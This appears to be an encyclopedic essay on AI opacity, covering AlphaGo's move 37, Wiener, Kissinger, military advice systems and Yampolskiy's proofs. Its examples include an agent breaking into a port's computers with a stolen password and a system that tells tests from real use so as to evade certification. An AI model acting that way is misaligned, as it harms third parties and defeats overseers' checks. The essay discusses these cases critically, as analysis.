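# Epistemic limits of AI systems that pursue goals by means their users do not understand

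## Knowing a system's goal without knowing its means

Many artificial intelligence (AI) systems pursue goals that people set, using steps that people did not set and often cannot follow. A user may know what such a system is for, and may have watched it succeed many times, without knowing how it succeeds or when it will fail. These limits are epistemic because they concern what people can know about a system, rather than what the system can do. The mathematician Norbert Wiener argued around 1960 that relying on machines without this knowledge is dangerous, and the former US secretary of state Henry Kissinger later returned to the theme with the Go-playing program AlphaGo in mind. The danger seems greatest in war and diplomacy, where some mistakes are irreversible.

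A system's *goal*, or objective, is the result that engineers train it or a user tells it to achieve, such as winning a game or finding out what a ship is carrying. Its *means*, or strategy, are the steps it takes to achieve that result, including steps nobody specified.

### How a system finds its own means

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one. No programmer could have worked out its play in advance. According to Dean's *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (2026), a game lasts around 150 moves with around 250 choices at each, which gives roughly 10^360 possible sequences of moves, too many for any computer to go through.

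DeepMind's engineers gave AlphaGo the rules of Go and a single reward at the end of each game that depended on whether it won or lost. It learned the rest through training. The engineers began with a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a great many adjustable numbers instead of written instructions, and trained it to imitate about 30 million moves by strong human players. On its own, this network won 11% of its games against an older Go program called Pachi. The engineers then had it play over a million games against earlier versions of itself, while an automatic procedure adjusted the numbers to make play that had led to a win more likely and play that had led to a loss less likely. After this, the network beat Pachi 85% of the time. Another network learned, from a further 30 million games of self-play, to estimate the chance of winning from a given position. During a match,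 AlphaGo combined its networks with a search that looked some moves ahead along promising lines and scored the positions it reached. The human games were the only examples of good moves the program was given, and nobody told it why any move was good.

DeepMind's later system, AlphaZero (2018), learned without examples. It began with only the rules, as the company's chief executive Demis Hassabis recalled in *From games to biology and beyond* (2026). It mastered chess within hours and beat Stockfish, one of the best specialised chess programs of the time, with strategies that were new even though people had already analysed the game heavily by computer. AlphaZero is the cleaner illustration of the two because people supplied the rules and the definition of winning, and training produced its way of playing.

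Language models, the systems behind chatbots, have less precisely defined goals than AlphaGo. Engineers first train a network to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text. They then train it further by rewarding answers that people rate highly or that a program can check, such as computer code that passes its tests. The user adds a final goal in ordinary words, and there may be no direct way to measure whether the system has achieved it. A reader's high rating is only an indirect measure of good advice, whereas winning is itself the goal in Go. AlphaGo could also search ahead because the rules of Go determine exactly what follows from each move, but nobody has such rules for how a foreign government will act.

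Some language models only give advice in text, and a person decides what to do with it. This is called *decision support*. Others, usually called agents, run searches, write and execute programs, or send messages, and each step depends on the result of the last. Unlike AlphaGo, both kinds can give reasons in words. An *explanation* is an account of why a system chose as it did, in terms a person can follow. It is *faithful* only if it describes what actually produced the output, and a language model can write a plausible explanation that is not faithful.

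### Move 37

The 37th move of AlphaGo's second game against Lee is the best-known product of this kind of training. It was a shoulder hit, a stone set diagonally against an opponent's stone, on the fifth line from the edge. Players normally use a shoulder hit to press the opponent's stones down and reduce their influence over the rest of the board. According to Go Magic's *Lee Sedol vs. AlphaGo What Really Happened in the Match*, which retells the match from the players' side, this one seemed to give territory away instead. Fan Hui, the European champion whom AlphaGo had beaten 5–0 five months earlier, said in Google Arts & Culture's *The story of AlphaGo* that it went "against all conventional teaching". A participant in the LessWrong forum discussion *what was so great about move 37* remembers that the commentator Michael Redmond, himself a professional, put the stone on his demonstration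 board and then moved it somewhere else, apparently because he thought the person entering the move had made a mistake. Lee thought for more than twelve minutes before replying, and went on to lose.

The value of the move is disputed. Hassabis calls it decisive because about a hundred moves later the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it. The main developer of KataGo, a freely available Go program far stronger than the AlphaGo of 2016, writes in the LessWrong discussion that modern programs' estimates of the balance of the game hardly shift at move 37 or over the next few moves. The developer adds that Lee's reply was fine and that both players had other options about as good. This account is better supported, since anyone can check it with KataGo, while Hassabis's only evidence is how the game turned out. Still, nobody now thinks the move was a mistake. In AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee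 Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), KataGo would have made one exchange first and then played the same move.

Accounts of move 37 usually repeat an estimate by DeepMind's engineers that a human had a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing it. Dean explains that this number came from the network trained to imitate human players, so it measures how unusual the move was for a human, not how good it was. Google gave the same probability for a move that a human did play, Lee's 78th in game four. A recent KataGo network, by contrast, gives move 37 a probability of about a quarter before any search begins. KataGo's developer takes this as a sign that finding the move depends more on trained judgment than on calculation.

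### Four questions a user may be unable to answer

"We don't know how it works" covers several different kinds of ignorance. A person who relies on a system may be unable to answer any of these:

1. Does the system's goal match what the user wants?
2. Will the plan reach that goal?
3. What else will the plan do?
4. Under what conditions will it fail?

In Go the goal is hardly in doubt, since the rules define winning and everyone wants to win. Even so, observers misjudged AlphaGo's goal. Its reward was the same for a win by half a point as for a win by thirty, and professionals who saw it settle for safe, modest gains against Fan Hui took this for timidity. Its moves had no side effects, because a Go stone does nothing outside the board. It was less certain that its plan would work, because AlphaGo could only estimate its chances of winning, and estimates that are good most of the time can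 still be bad at a particular moment.

AlphaGo was about ten points ahead in game four when Lee played move 78. Go Magic reports that, judging by later programs' analysis, the move should not have worked, but AlphaGo failed to find the right reply, made further errors and lost. Its three straight wins before that had not revealed the weakness. Programmers can now say somewhat more about where such weaknesses lie. KataGo's developer places them in long, sharp sequences that require precise calculation, and notes that top professionals still occasionally out-calculate the programs there. Lantz reports in *go lives* that in 2026 the Korean champion Shin Jinseo won two of three games against KataGo with a two-stone handicap, a small head start. It is useful to know that a program is weaker in sharp positions, but that is much less than knowing which position will beat it.

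Away from the board, all four questions can be open at once. Suppose a coastguard officer tells a language-model agent to find out what a freighter is carrying. The officer wants to know what is in the hold, but the agent may treat a copy of the cargo declaration as success. Even with the right goal, it may find nothing. Or it may get the answer by logging in to a port's computers with somebody else's password, which breaks the law and alerts the ship's owner. A method that works on honest shipping firms will also fail on a smuggler who forges the papers, which is the case the officer cares about. The agent's *track record*, its observed successes and failures on past cases, is mostly evidence about whether the plan will work in similar cases. It is a poor guide to side effects that nobody recorded and to conditions the agent has not yet faced.

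### Kinds of opacity

A system is *opaque* when people cannot tell how it gets from its inputs to its outputs. The philosopher Paul Humphreys, writing about computer simulations in 2009, gave the definition that much later work starts from. He called a process opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", roughly, everything about it that bears on what one can know through it. Opacity is therefore relative to a person, as Zednik stresses in *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019), and the same system may be opaque to a user and clear to its designer. Humphreys called opacity *essential* when the person could not come to know those elements at all. Zednik adds that this impossibility is practical and depends on limited time, money and computing power.

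The reference to a time in Humphreys's definition also matters, because experts could catch up with some of AlphaGo's ideas within about a year. *Innovations of AlphaGo* (Baker and Fan 2017) described an early corner invasion that was long considered bad in Go theory. AlphaGo played it without a few of the usual exchanges, it proved sound on inspection, and at least one professional had already tried it in an official game. Researchers have since run experiments on how much people can learn this way. An amateur in the LessWrong discussion describes how old opening sequences vanished because players had "been told they are now bad", although they lacked the skill to see why. Those players showed *deference*, which means believing or acting on an output because the system produced it.

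In a 2016 article on machine learning, Jenna Burrell sorted opacity by its cause. In the terms *Data over dialogue* (2025) uses for this scheme, *intentional concealment* occurs when an organisation keeps a system's workings from outsiders, *technical illiteracy* when the user lacks the training to understand them, and *cognitive mismatch* when the system's mathematics involves so many quantities at once that nobody can translate it into human reasoning. Burrell separated the causes because they need different remedies, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) applies the same reasoning to the oversight of AI. A law can compel disclosure, and a defence ministry can hire people who read code, but neither step resolves a cognitive mismatch.

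AlphaGo is close to a pure case of mismatch. DeepMind published the method, Dean teaches it to students, and one of the company's own engineers called it "a very, very simple program". *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) sets out Kathleen Creel's distinctions between knowing how an algorithm works as a whole, knowing how the code carries it out, and knowing how a particular run went, with its hardware and data. DeepMind's engineers could have all three kinds of knowledge about AlphaGo and still be unable to say why it played on the fifth line. One reason is its size. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) points out that people who are competent to understand a machine may fail in practice because it has too many connections for anyone to examine. The other reason is what Humphreys later called *representational opacity*. The quantities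 inside a network may have no clear meaning for its users, who then, according to *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026), cannot tell how the network represents the thing they are studying.

Vincent Müller's *Deep opacity in AI* (2025) distinguishes three kinds of opacity by who lacks knowledge of how a system reached its output. Opacity is *shallow* when the person affected does not know but the institution running the system could find out. In *standard* opacity, the familiar "black box", the experts do not know either. Opacity is *deep* when no expert could know, however carefully the system was designed. Müller argues for this last category from data protection, where nobody can say what information a dataset will reveal because that depends on future methods of analysis and on other data that someone may combine with it. A similar argument, which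 is not Müller's, can be made about strategy, since what a plan will do in a crisis depends partly on adversaries and other machines that do not yet exist when anyone can inspect the plan. The analogy is imperfect because a commander needs to know how a plan fares against likely opponents, not every possible one.

Müller also argues that opacity should trouble anyone who makes decisions. People who ask why a bank refused a loan want reasons that would justify the refusal, as well as its causes. Someone who acts on an opaque output can give no such reason except that the system produced it.

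### Understanding, verifying and predicting

To understand a result is to know why it is right. To verify it is to check that it is right, which may not require knowing how anyone found it. To predict a system is to say beforehand what it will do, or at least whether it will succeed. People often have one of these abilities without another. Anyone can verify the factors of a large number by multiplying them together, without knowing how a program found them. Sailors predicted the tides long before anyone understood them, and meteorologists understand the physics of weather but cannot forecast it a month ahead.

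At the end of 2016 a stronger version of AlphaGo played sixty online games against leading professionals and won them all. By then a spectator could confidently predict that AlphaGo would win but could hardly predict its next move. Verifying move 37 took longer, and the verification is still qualified. AlphaGo's win in that game does not show that the particular move was good. KataGo confirms that it was. But KataGo is also a neural network combined with search, so a user who accepts its evaluation is relying on one opaque system to check another. KataGo's developer doubts that anyone can usefully put the reason for the move into words, because the choice depends on a feel for which positions are better over the next 50 to 100 moves. The developer thinks that if modern professionals feel differently about such moves, they have mostly absorbed this through practice. A verbal explanation might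 only stop people from asking questions, without helping them understand the move.

Users cannot conclusively check some advice before they act on it. If a system forecasts how a rival government will respond to an ultimatum, users cannot verify the forecast the way they could verify a factorization, by multiplying the factors. The only conclusive test is to send the ultimatum.

An error is *irreversible* when nobody can undo the harm or compensate for it. Lee Sedol lost the second game but started the third on an empty board, whereas a crew that mistakes an airliner for a bomber and shoots it down cannot bring back the passengers. Some decisions are reversible only for a time. An officer can cancel an order to fire until the missile launches.

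## The argument from Wiener to Kissinger and his successors

### Wiener on understanding that comes too late

By the late 1950s a program at IBM had learned to play checkers better than the man who wrote it. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) took this as evidence against the common belief that nothing can come out of a machine except what people put into it. People who held this belief usually inferred that a machine's makers could always step in and correct it.

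The simplest game-playing machines Wiener described score each possible move with a weighted sum of quantities the programmer has chosen, such as pieces gained and freedom to move. A learning machine also stops from time to time to search its record of past games for weights that fit the wins better than the losses. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of this, the checkers machines clearly outplayed their programmers.

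Wiener granted that people might comprehend every element of such a machine's behaviour "sooner or later", but he worried that the machine would have finished by then, so that any criticism would come too late to matter. An off switch does not solve this problem, because somebody has to know when to use it. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand up because he cannot sense his body's position. He also imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsalable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

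Wiener thought that learning machines might well come to control the button in a "push-button war". Nobody could train them on real wars of that kind, because fighting enough of them to learn from would probably wipe out humanity, and the weapons would change in the meantime. The machines would have to learn from war games, as officers do, and a war game needs rules for deciding who has won. If those rules leave out something the country cares about, a machine may find a policy that wins "a nominal victory on points" but destroys the country.

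In this example, the goal is badly specified and people realize too late what the machine is doing. People can stop a machine with a bad goal if it acts slowly, but not if its action is "fast and irrevocable". Wiener concluded that people who use a machine that fast must be sure its purpose is the one they really want and not "a colorful imitation of it". That condition is too weak, because a machine with exactly the right purpose can still have a bad plan, as AlphaGo did after Lee's move 78.

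### Samuel's refutation

Arthur Samuel, who wrote the IBM program, answered Wiener in *Science* that September. In a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he insisted that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will. He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own, or "subsidiary intentions" that it derives from them by following the programmer's rules.

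Samuel was right that his program had no goal of its own and that he had decided what counted as winning. But Wiener was worried about what Samuel called "subsidiary intentions", the means a machine works out for itself, and Samuel's own results show how little a programmer may know about them. In his 1959 paper on checkers, Samuel reported that the program needed only the rules, "a sense of direction" and a rough list of features that might matter. He did not specify how much each feature should count, or even whether it should count for or against a position. Someone can write a rule for generating a sequence of numbers without knowing the millionth number, and Samuel was in much the same position with his program's moves.

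Samuel's reply is more effective against another part of Wiener's article. Wiener compared intelligent machines to the clever Greek slave who ends up dominating a duller Roman master, and wrote that complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together. This comparison works only if the machine has wishes of its own. Wiener's argument about timing does not depend on that assumption, so Samuel's objection does not refute it.

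Samuel (1981) later described Wiener's concern as "an almost paranoid obsession" and his fears as largely unjustified, since computers had done a great deal of good. By Samuel's own account, most of that good came from storing and processing information, so we can infer little from it about a learning machine in command of missiles. Samuel also endorsed an earlier remark of Wiener's, that the danger in machines is a "material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". A war game with badly chosen rules for victory would be a fair example of such an embodiment, so the two men agreed more on this point than Samuel thought.

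### Kissinger's three concerns

Henry Kissinger came to the subject almost by accident at a conference around 2015. He was about to skip a session on AI when the speaker began to describe a program that would soon challenge the world's Go champions. The Atlantic published his resulting essay, *How the Enlightenment Ends*, in 2018.

Kissinger's first concern was that AI may produce results nobody intended. He thought AI systems were more likely to misinterpret their instructions for lack of context than to revolt. His example was Tay, a chatbot designed to make friendly conversation in the style of a 19-year-old girl, which instead made racist and sexist remarks. He also feared that small deviations might go unnoticed and build up into catastrophic ones.

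Kissinger's second concern is that AI may change how people think even when it achieves exactly what they intended. He wrote that Go players used to play partly to learn strategies they could apply elsewhere in life, whereas the program's only purpose was to win. People who copy its methods, or simply accept its results, may lose the habit of reasoning for themselves.

The third concern is that AI may reach its goal without being able to explain why its actions were the best ones. Wiener had not raised this, at least not in this form. He thought human understanding would come late, while Kissinger asked whether machine decisions might "surpass the explanatory powers of human language and reason" altogether. The evidence from Go so far favours Wiener's milder version. Kissinger wrote in 2018 that people had not yet learned to overcome AlphaGo's moves, but by then professionals had caught up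 with some of its ideas.

An unexplained success can be dangerous, and Kissinger worried about its effect on whole societies. Civilizations have always had some way of explaining the world to themselves, whether religion, reason or ideology, and he doubted that people could live well in a world they could not interpret. A minister or a general has a more practical reason to worry, because anyone who does not know why a method worked has trouble telling whether it will work again in different circumstances.

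### What the later works add on war and diplomacy

The 2018 essay has little to do with war. Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher (2019) introduced the subject in *The Metamorphosis*, warning that AI might destabilize nuclear détente. Eric Schmidt had run Google, and Daniel Huttenlocher was a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The three developed the theme in a book, *The Age of AI* (2021), where they wrote that "the introduction of nonhuman logic to military systems will transform strategy". The political scientist Joseph Nye quoted that line in his review, *Our AI Odyssey* (Nye, 2021). According to Nye, the problem arises when two such systems face each other. The outcome depends on both, so people may be unable to foresee it even if each side has tested its own system thoroughly. Speed makes this worse, because it leaves less time for anyone to intervene and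 increases the temptation to strike first.

The book's main remedy is for societies to use an AI system only after its makers have shown through testing that it is reliable, with professional certification and auditors to enforce the rule. Nye agreed with the diagnosis but complained that the book offered too little on how people could control AI. *Artificial Intelligence and Galileo's Telescope*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology, makes the sharper objection that a clever system could evade the tests. Volkswagen's cars met emissions limits during inspections but exceeded them on the road. The comparison is not exact, since Volkswagen's engineers cheated on purpose, but any system that can distinguish a test from real use makes a certificate less valuable. Military systems pose a further problem, which Wiener had already seen, because they would have to be tested in war games.

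In *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023), Kissinger and Graham Allison looked to the nuclear era for precedents. The United States and the Soviet Union banned tests in the atmosphere and limited missile defences while remaining deadly rivals, and it helped that each could count the other's weapons. AI is harder to count because private companies develop it and its deployment is difficult to observe. It also advances too quickly for negotiations that last decades. Kissinger and Allison therefore wanted talks between Washington and Beijing before either country had built AI into its security system.

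Kissinger, Mundie and Schmidt (2024) gave separate chapters to politics, security and strategy in *Genesis*, a book published a year after Kissinger died in November 2023. Craig Mundie, the new co-author, is a former Microsoft executive. The three men's fullest short statement on war and diplomacy, *War and Peace in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, appeared in Foreign Affairs the same month as the book. In it, Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie (2024) asked what would make a machine stop fighting. They argued that armies have shown restraint because they knew their own weaknesses, and that wars have ended when one side found the pain intolerable, but that a machine feels no pain. They compared it to a chess program that nobody has told how the game ends, which "could play to the very last pawn". This is the same problem as Wiener's nominal victory, except that the missing rule is now when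 to stop.

The three are more hopeful about diplomacy. *War and Peace in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* suggests that AI might find settlements that no human negotiator has thought of, and that rival governments might accept its impartiality much as a divorcing couple accepts a mediator. The authors do worry that people would then trust machines too much, or themselves too little. They say less about the more immediate difficulty that a government has to defend a treaty's terms at home, which would be hard if the only reason it could give were that a machine had proposed them.

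The 2024 essay is less pessimistic than Wiener was in one respect. It predicts that AI will make weapons more precise and so narrow the gap between what commanders intend and what happens. That may well be true of hitting a target, but precision doesn't ensure that the commander has chosen the right target or that the enemy will respond as expected.

### The commander's dilemma

Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie also expected some stability to last as long as people remained the main actors and AI only informed and advised them. In *Alien Oracles* (2025), Andrew Hill, who holds a chair of management at the US Army War College, and Dustin Blair, an artillery specialist at the Army's Cyber Command, found danger in the advice itself. They worried that commanders would become the agents of a machine's strategy, which may be brilliant but which they cannot understand. The more usual worry is that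 machines will carry out human orders badly.

Their argument rests on three principles. The first, which they call strategic acuity, is that advanced AI will form far better strategic judgments than people in certain complex domains. It can find faint patterns in huge collections of data, such as the records of millions of war games, and discover new strategies by playing against itself. The second is that the more creative and non-obvious a machine's judgment is, the less commanders will understand it at first. Hill and Blair illustrate this with AlphaGo's move 37 and with AlphaStar, a DeepMind program for the video game StarCraft II whose strategies struck top players as "unimaginably unusual".

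The last principle is a practical limit on explanation. The system may produce a comforting explanation that is not faithful to its actual reasoning. Hill and Blair compare such an explanation to the story of Santa Claus, which satisfies a child about where the presents came from. Even if the explanation were faithful, officers at war would rarely have time to confirm that.

Under these principles, the commander must either follow the advice and stake lives on a plan that nobody on the staff understands, or reject it and risk defeat by an enemy who followed such advice. Hill and Blair propose having several independently built AIs check one another before a plan reaches the commander.

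They introduce the dilemma with Ulysses Grant's Vicksburg campaign of 1863, in which Grant left his supply lines behind and marched deep into enemy territory. His subordinate William Sherman thought the plan reckless but obeyed, and Vicksburg fell. The story fits the problem less well than it seems to, because Sherman understood Grant's plan and disagreed about the risk. He also knew and trusted Grant. Besides, plans that horrify experienced officers are usually bad, and people remember Vicksburg because Grant's worked.

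### The argument in numbered premises

These writers emphasise different things, but their reasoning fits together into one argument:

1. People set a system's goal, and the system finds means that nobody specified.
2. In some fields those means work better than any that people would have chosen.
3. People often cannot understand or check the means before they have to act.
4. The goal as people specify it may leave out things they care about, and the means may damage those things.
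5. In war and diplomacy, some of the resulting errors are irreversible.
6. A state that refuses such a system's advice risks defeat by a state that accepts it.
7. Nobody should take an irreversible step without good grounds for expecting it to serve what they want, and neither past success nor a plausible explanation is enough.

The conclusion is that relying on such systems in war and statecraft is dangerous, and that refusing to do so may also be dangerous.

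All of these premises are empirical except the last, which is about what counts as a good reason to act. Some of the empirical premises are better supported than others. Samuel's checkers program already showed that machines find means nobody specified, and no one disputes that some errors in war are irreversible. Whether people can check the means in time varies from case to case, and the premise about defeat is a forecast. There is strong evidence that AI produces better strategy than people in board games, but much weaker evidence that it does so in war.

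Wiener's argument for caution assumes only that people cannot follow a machine's means in time, that its goal may be wrong and that nobody can undo the error. Hill and Blair must add the claims about superior strategy and defeat, because without them a commander could reject the advice. They would also dispute part of the last premise. They think a military learns to trust by seeing results, and that agreement among independent systems can justify acting on a plan whose reasoning people still do not understand.

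### Does AI set its own ends?

Kissinger misidentified the difference between AI and earlier automation. In a 2018 essay, he wrote that automation deals with means, while AI "deals with ends; it establishes its own objectives". But AlphaGo's engineers set its objective, and it found only the means. Kissinger acknowledged as much elsewhere in the essay, where he wrote that "AI knows only one purpose: to win" and that it was likely to win "any game assigned to it". By 2023 he had moved his claim into the future, and he and Allison wanted restraints in place "before machines begin to set their own objectives", which they said some experts expected within about five years.

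Read charitably, Kissinger's claim is that a system pursuing a distant goal has to choose nearer goals along the way, such as influence over the centre of the board or, for the coastguard's agent, access to a port's computers. Nobody gave the system these nearer goals, and it makes little difference to the port's owner whether the agent broke in as an end or only as a means. On this reading, Kissinger is describing Samuel's "subsidiary intentions" without Samuel's reassurance, and the argument doesn't need the stronger version of his claim.

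The difference still matters for what people should do. If machines chose their own final ends, specifying goals more carefully would not help much. If people choose the ends and machines find the means, governments can start now on stating more exactly what they want and finding out what a plan will do besides achieving it. Training might also leave a system with aims its engineers never rewarded, which would make Kissinger's claim literally true. But that is a separate hypothesis, and neither AlphaGo nor Tay is evidence for it.

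### From games to war

The principle that creativity and comprehensibility vary inversely is partly true by definition, because Hill and Blair speak of "creativity and non-obviousness", and people do not immediately grasp a non-obvious plan. The more interesting claim is that a machine's best plans will tend to be ones that people cannot follow in the time they have. Hill and Blair measured neither creativity nor comprehensibility, and the evidence from Go is mixed. Players could soon check AlphaGo's unorthodox corner invasion, although they may never be able to explain move 37 in words. Move 37 is also weak support for the claim because experts disagree about how much it mattered.

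Nearly all the other evidence comes from games too, and games have features that war lacks. The rules are fixed and complete, so a program can play millions of games against itself and learn from each one exactly what counts as winning. StarCraft II is closer to war than Go is, because players act at the same time and cannot see everything their opponent is doing, but its rules are just as fixed. These features allow a program to become superhuman, and they allow spectators to discover that a baffling move was good, because the program goes on to win that game and later ones.

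A system trained on war games learns the rules of the war game. If it recommends something baffling, the commander cannot tell from the outside whether it has found something about war that people have missed or a quirk in the simulation that does not exist in the real world. This uncertainty weakens Hill and Blair's case that the advice will be brilliant, but it does not make the advice any safer or lessen Wiener's worry about nominal victories.

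*The Age of AI* gives a better example from outside games. In 2020, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used AI to search for ways of killing bacteria that nobody had discovered or explained, and it led them to a new antibiotic, halicin. The inverse relationship may therefore also hold in some parts of science. But scientists can test a drug on bacteria, then on mice, and stop if something goes wrong, whereas a general staff cannot test a campaign plan in a series of real wars before relying on it.

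The dilemma also depends on the claim that refusal means defeat. Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher wrote in 2019 that trying to halt AI would only hand the future to others, and they repeated the point in *The Age of AI*. The reviewer for Issues in Science and Technology called this technological determinism, which assumes an outcome that people could still contest. Kissinger's later work with Allison only partly supports the reviewer. They found no case of a great power giving up a technology that a feared competitor might use to threaten its survival, but they did find rivals who kept such a technology and agreed not to use it in certain ways. A similar agreement might keep opaque advice out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons, though it would be very hard to enforce, because inspectors cannot check whose advice a president is following the way they can count missiles.

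## What can be proved about predicting and explaining a more capable system

The claim that people often cannot understand or check a machine's means before they have to act rests mostly on examples from games. Some researchers have tried to prove this claim or a similar one. Their proofs vary in strength, and most rule out less than their titles suggest.

### Predicting a smarter system's moves

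Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, set out to prove that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions of a smarter-than-human system, even if they know its goal. The proof is short:

1. Suppose a person could accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence, which by definition is smarter than any person.
2. That person could then make the same decisions.
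3. Anyone who can make the same decisions is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. No person is that smart, so the supposition is false.

Someone who could predict all of AlphaGo's moves in time could play Go as well as AlphaGo by making those moves on another board. A weaker player must therefore get some of the moves wrong, including some that affect the result. But the weaker player might still predict 95 moves in 100 correctly and lose because of the other five. Yampolskiy accepts that people can predict a more capable system better than chance.

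The second step is the doubtful one, because a person with a copy of the program and plenty of time can find its next move by running it, or in principle by doing the arithmetic on paper, which takes patience more than intelligence. Yampolskiy might reply that the copy is then doing the predicting. In practice, a commander who runs the copy in advance learns only what it does in the situations somebody thought to test, and the enemy will create others.

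The proof also does not show that people cannot foresee failures. A weak player who has learned a sequence that a Go program plays badly can predict the program's replies in that sequence. A system can also surprise people without being more capable than they are, because it may search among options they tend to overlook. Yampolskiy suggests, as a rule of thumb, that surprise grows in proportion to the gap in intelligence. Lee's move 78 counts against this rule, because the weaker player surprised the stronger one.

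Yampolskiy also cites Rice's theorem, which shows that no single method can decide, for every possible program, whether the program will behave in a given non-trivial way. Engineers can still prove a good deal about a particular program, especially if they wrote it to make such proofs possible.

### Predicting the outcome without the moves

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk whom Yampolskiy quotes, described a "weird balance between the unpredictability of actions and the predictability of outcomes". For example, someone betting on AlphaGo in its sixty online games could have been confident that it would win without being able to predict its moves, because it would choose whichever moves led to a win. Similarly, someone who sets a thermostat to 20°C knows roughly how warm the room will be this evening, but not when the heating will come on.

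The philosopher Daniel Dennett had described this way of predicting in 1971. To take the *intentional stance* towards something is to treat it as a rational agent, working out what it ought to want and believe in its situation and expecting it to do whatever serves those wants, given those beliefs. Dennett's example was a chess computer too complicated for its opponent to predict from its wiring or program. The opponent's best hope is to ask which move would be most rational. The opponent can predict a specific move this way when they can find the best one, for instance when there is only one way out of check. They can seldom do so against a much stronger machine, but they can still predict that it will win.

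Such a bet requires knowing the system's goal and having evidence that the system is competent in the conditions at hand. How much evidence past results provide is a statistical question. The bet also leaves much unpredicted, because an "outcome" usually covers many possibilities. "AlphaGo wins" covers an enormous number of final boards, all equally acceptable. But "the agent finds out what the freighter is carrying" covers both asking the owner and breaking into a port's computers. Yampolskiy asserts, but does not show, that the great majority of paths to any desirable state are unsafe, though even a single unsafe path is a danger if the system takes it.

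People can also rule out some outcomes. Yampolskiy reports Michael Nielsen's objection that the laws of physics exclude many futures, however intelligent machines become. Engineers can add their own restrictions. A Go program that can only place stones on a board will do no harm outside the game, whatever it plays. This undermines Yampolskiy's conclusion that unpredictability makes completely safe AI impossible forever, because unpredictable moves are harmless if every available move is harmless. But a war plan can't be restricted in this way, because it has to affect the world outside the computer to be useful.

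### Checking a plan once someone has proposed it

The proof concerns prediction, and a person who could never have predicted a plan may still be able to check it. *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2019) gives the example of a chess program that justifies sacrificing its queen by showing that the sacrifice forces checkmate in 12 moves. The opponent replies 11 times before the mate. If there is only one legal reply each time, a club player can follow the whole line. With two replies each time there are 2^11, or 2,048, lines to check, and with three there are 177,147. That is too many to check by hand, but a small program containing only the rules of chess can check them easily, and such a program, unlike KataGo, is not itself opaque.

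Officers checking a blockade plan can confirm that the ships have enough fuel and will arrive on time, but they have no complete list of the enemy's possible responses.

### Can an explanation be both exact and understandable?

Yampolskiy's main claim in that paper is that some decisions of advanced AI have no explanation that is both "100% accurate" and comprehensible. He imagines a bank whose neural network weighs a hundred facts about each loan applicant. An explanation that lists every fact and every weight in the network is accurate but useless. One that includes only the top two facts omits the other 98, which also contributed.

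He supports the claim with a counting argument. A useful explanation has to be shorter than the full model but keep everything relevant to the decision, so he treats explaining as a kind of lossless compression. There are 2^N strings of N zeros and ones but only 2^N − 1 shorter strings, so no method can shorten all of them without losing information. For N = 3, there are eight strings and only seven shorter ones, counting the empty string.

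The arithmetic is right, but it shows only that some strings resist compression, not that a trained network's decisions are among them. An explanation of one decision also does not have to preserve the whole model. "With one debt fewer, you would have got the loan" leaves out almost everything about the network and may be exactly true. Similarly, the forced checkmate completely justifies the queen sacrifice in a few lines, although it does not show what happened inside the program when it chose the move.

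Yampolskiy adds an argument from Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, which shows that some true statements of arithmetic have no proof within a given formal system. If decisions correspond to statements and explanations to proofs, then some decisions have no explanation. He concedes that this correspondence may not preserve meaning, and if it doesn't, it is hard to see how the conclusion follows. Any decision a computer makes results from a finite series of steps that someone could record. As Yampolskiy also points out, the record may be far too long for anyone to read, which seems a much better reason to expect that people will be unable to follow some explanations.

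His standard is also one that people fail. As he notes, most of us cannot explain how we recognise a face.

### Searching for a concept the listener shares

In *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable*, Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin (2025) ask whether an explanation can fail even if the explainer is honest, the listener is willing and they communicate perfectly. They represent the explainer's knowledge as a network of N_R concepts. The listener already has N_K of them, but neither party knows which. To explain a new concept, the explainer has to find a concept that the listener shares and build a chain from it to the new one. The explainer tries one concept at a time, and the listener accepts a chain of any length.

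The listener lacks the new concept itself, which leaves N_R − 1 to try. Suppose the explainer goes through them in random order. The N_K shared concepts split the unshared ones into N_K + 1 groups: those before the first shared concept, those between the first and the second, and so on up to those after the last. There are N_R − 1 − N_K unshared concepts and the groups are equally large on average, so the explainer can expect (N_R − 1 − N_K)/(N_K + 1) failures before the first success. Adding the successful step gives

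expected number of steps = N_R/(N_K + 1).

If 9 of 1,000 concepts are shared, the explainer needs 100 steps on average, compared with 10 if 99 are shared. At one minute per step, the average time falls from 100 minutes to 10, which matters to officers who have to decide within half an hour.

The first formula in Truong and colleagues' paper, which simplifies to N_K/(N_R − t), gives the chance of success at step t if every earlier step has failed. They write it as the probability that success comes at step t, which is easy to misread, but their text makes the condition clear. With 9 shared concepts in 1,000, this conditional probability is 0.9% at the first step and 1% at the hundredth. The chance that the first success comes at exactly the hundredth step is only about 0.4%, because the search has usually ended by then.

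Truong and colleagues conclude that the expertise that makes a system valuable also makes it harder to explain, because the expected number of steps grows with N_R. That follows only if the number of shared concepts stays the same. A system with 10,000 concepts that shares 99 of them needs 100 steps, the same as one with 1,000 that shares 9. Language models learn largely from what people have written, so a model that knows more probably also shares more concepts with its users.

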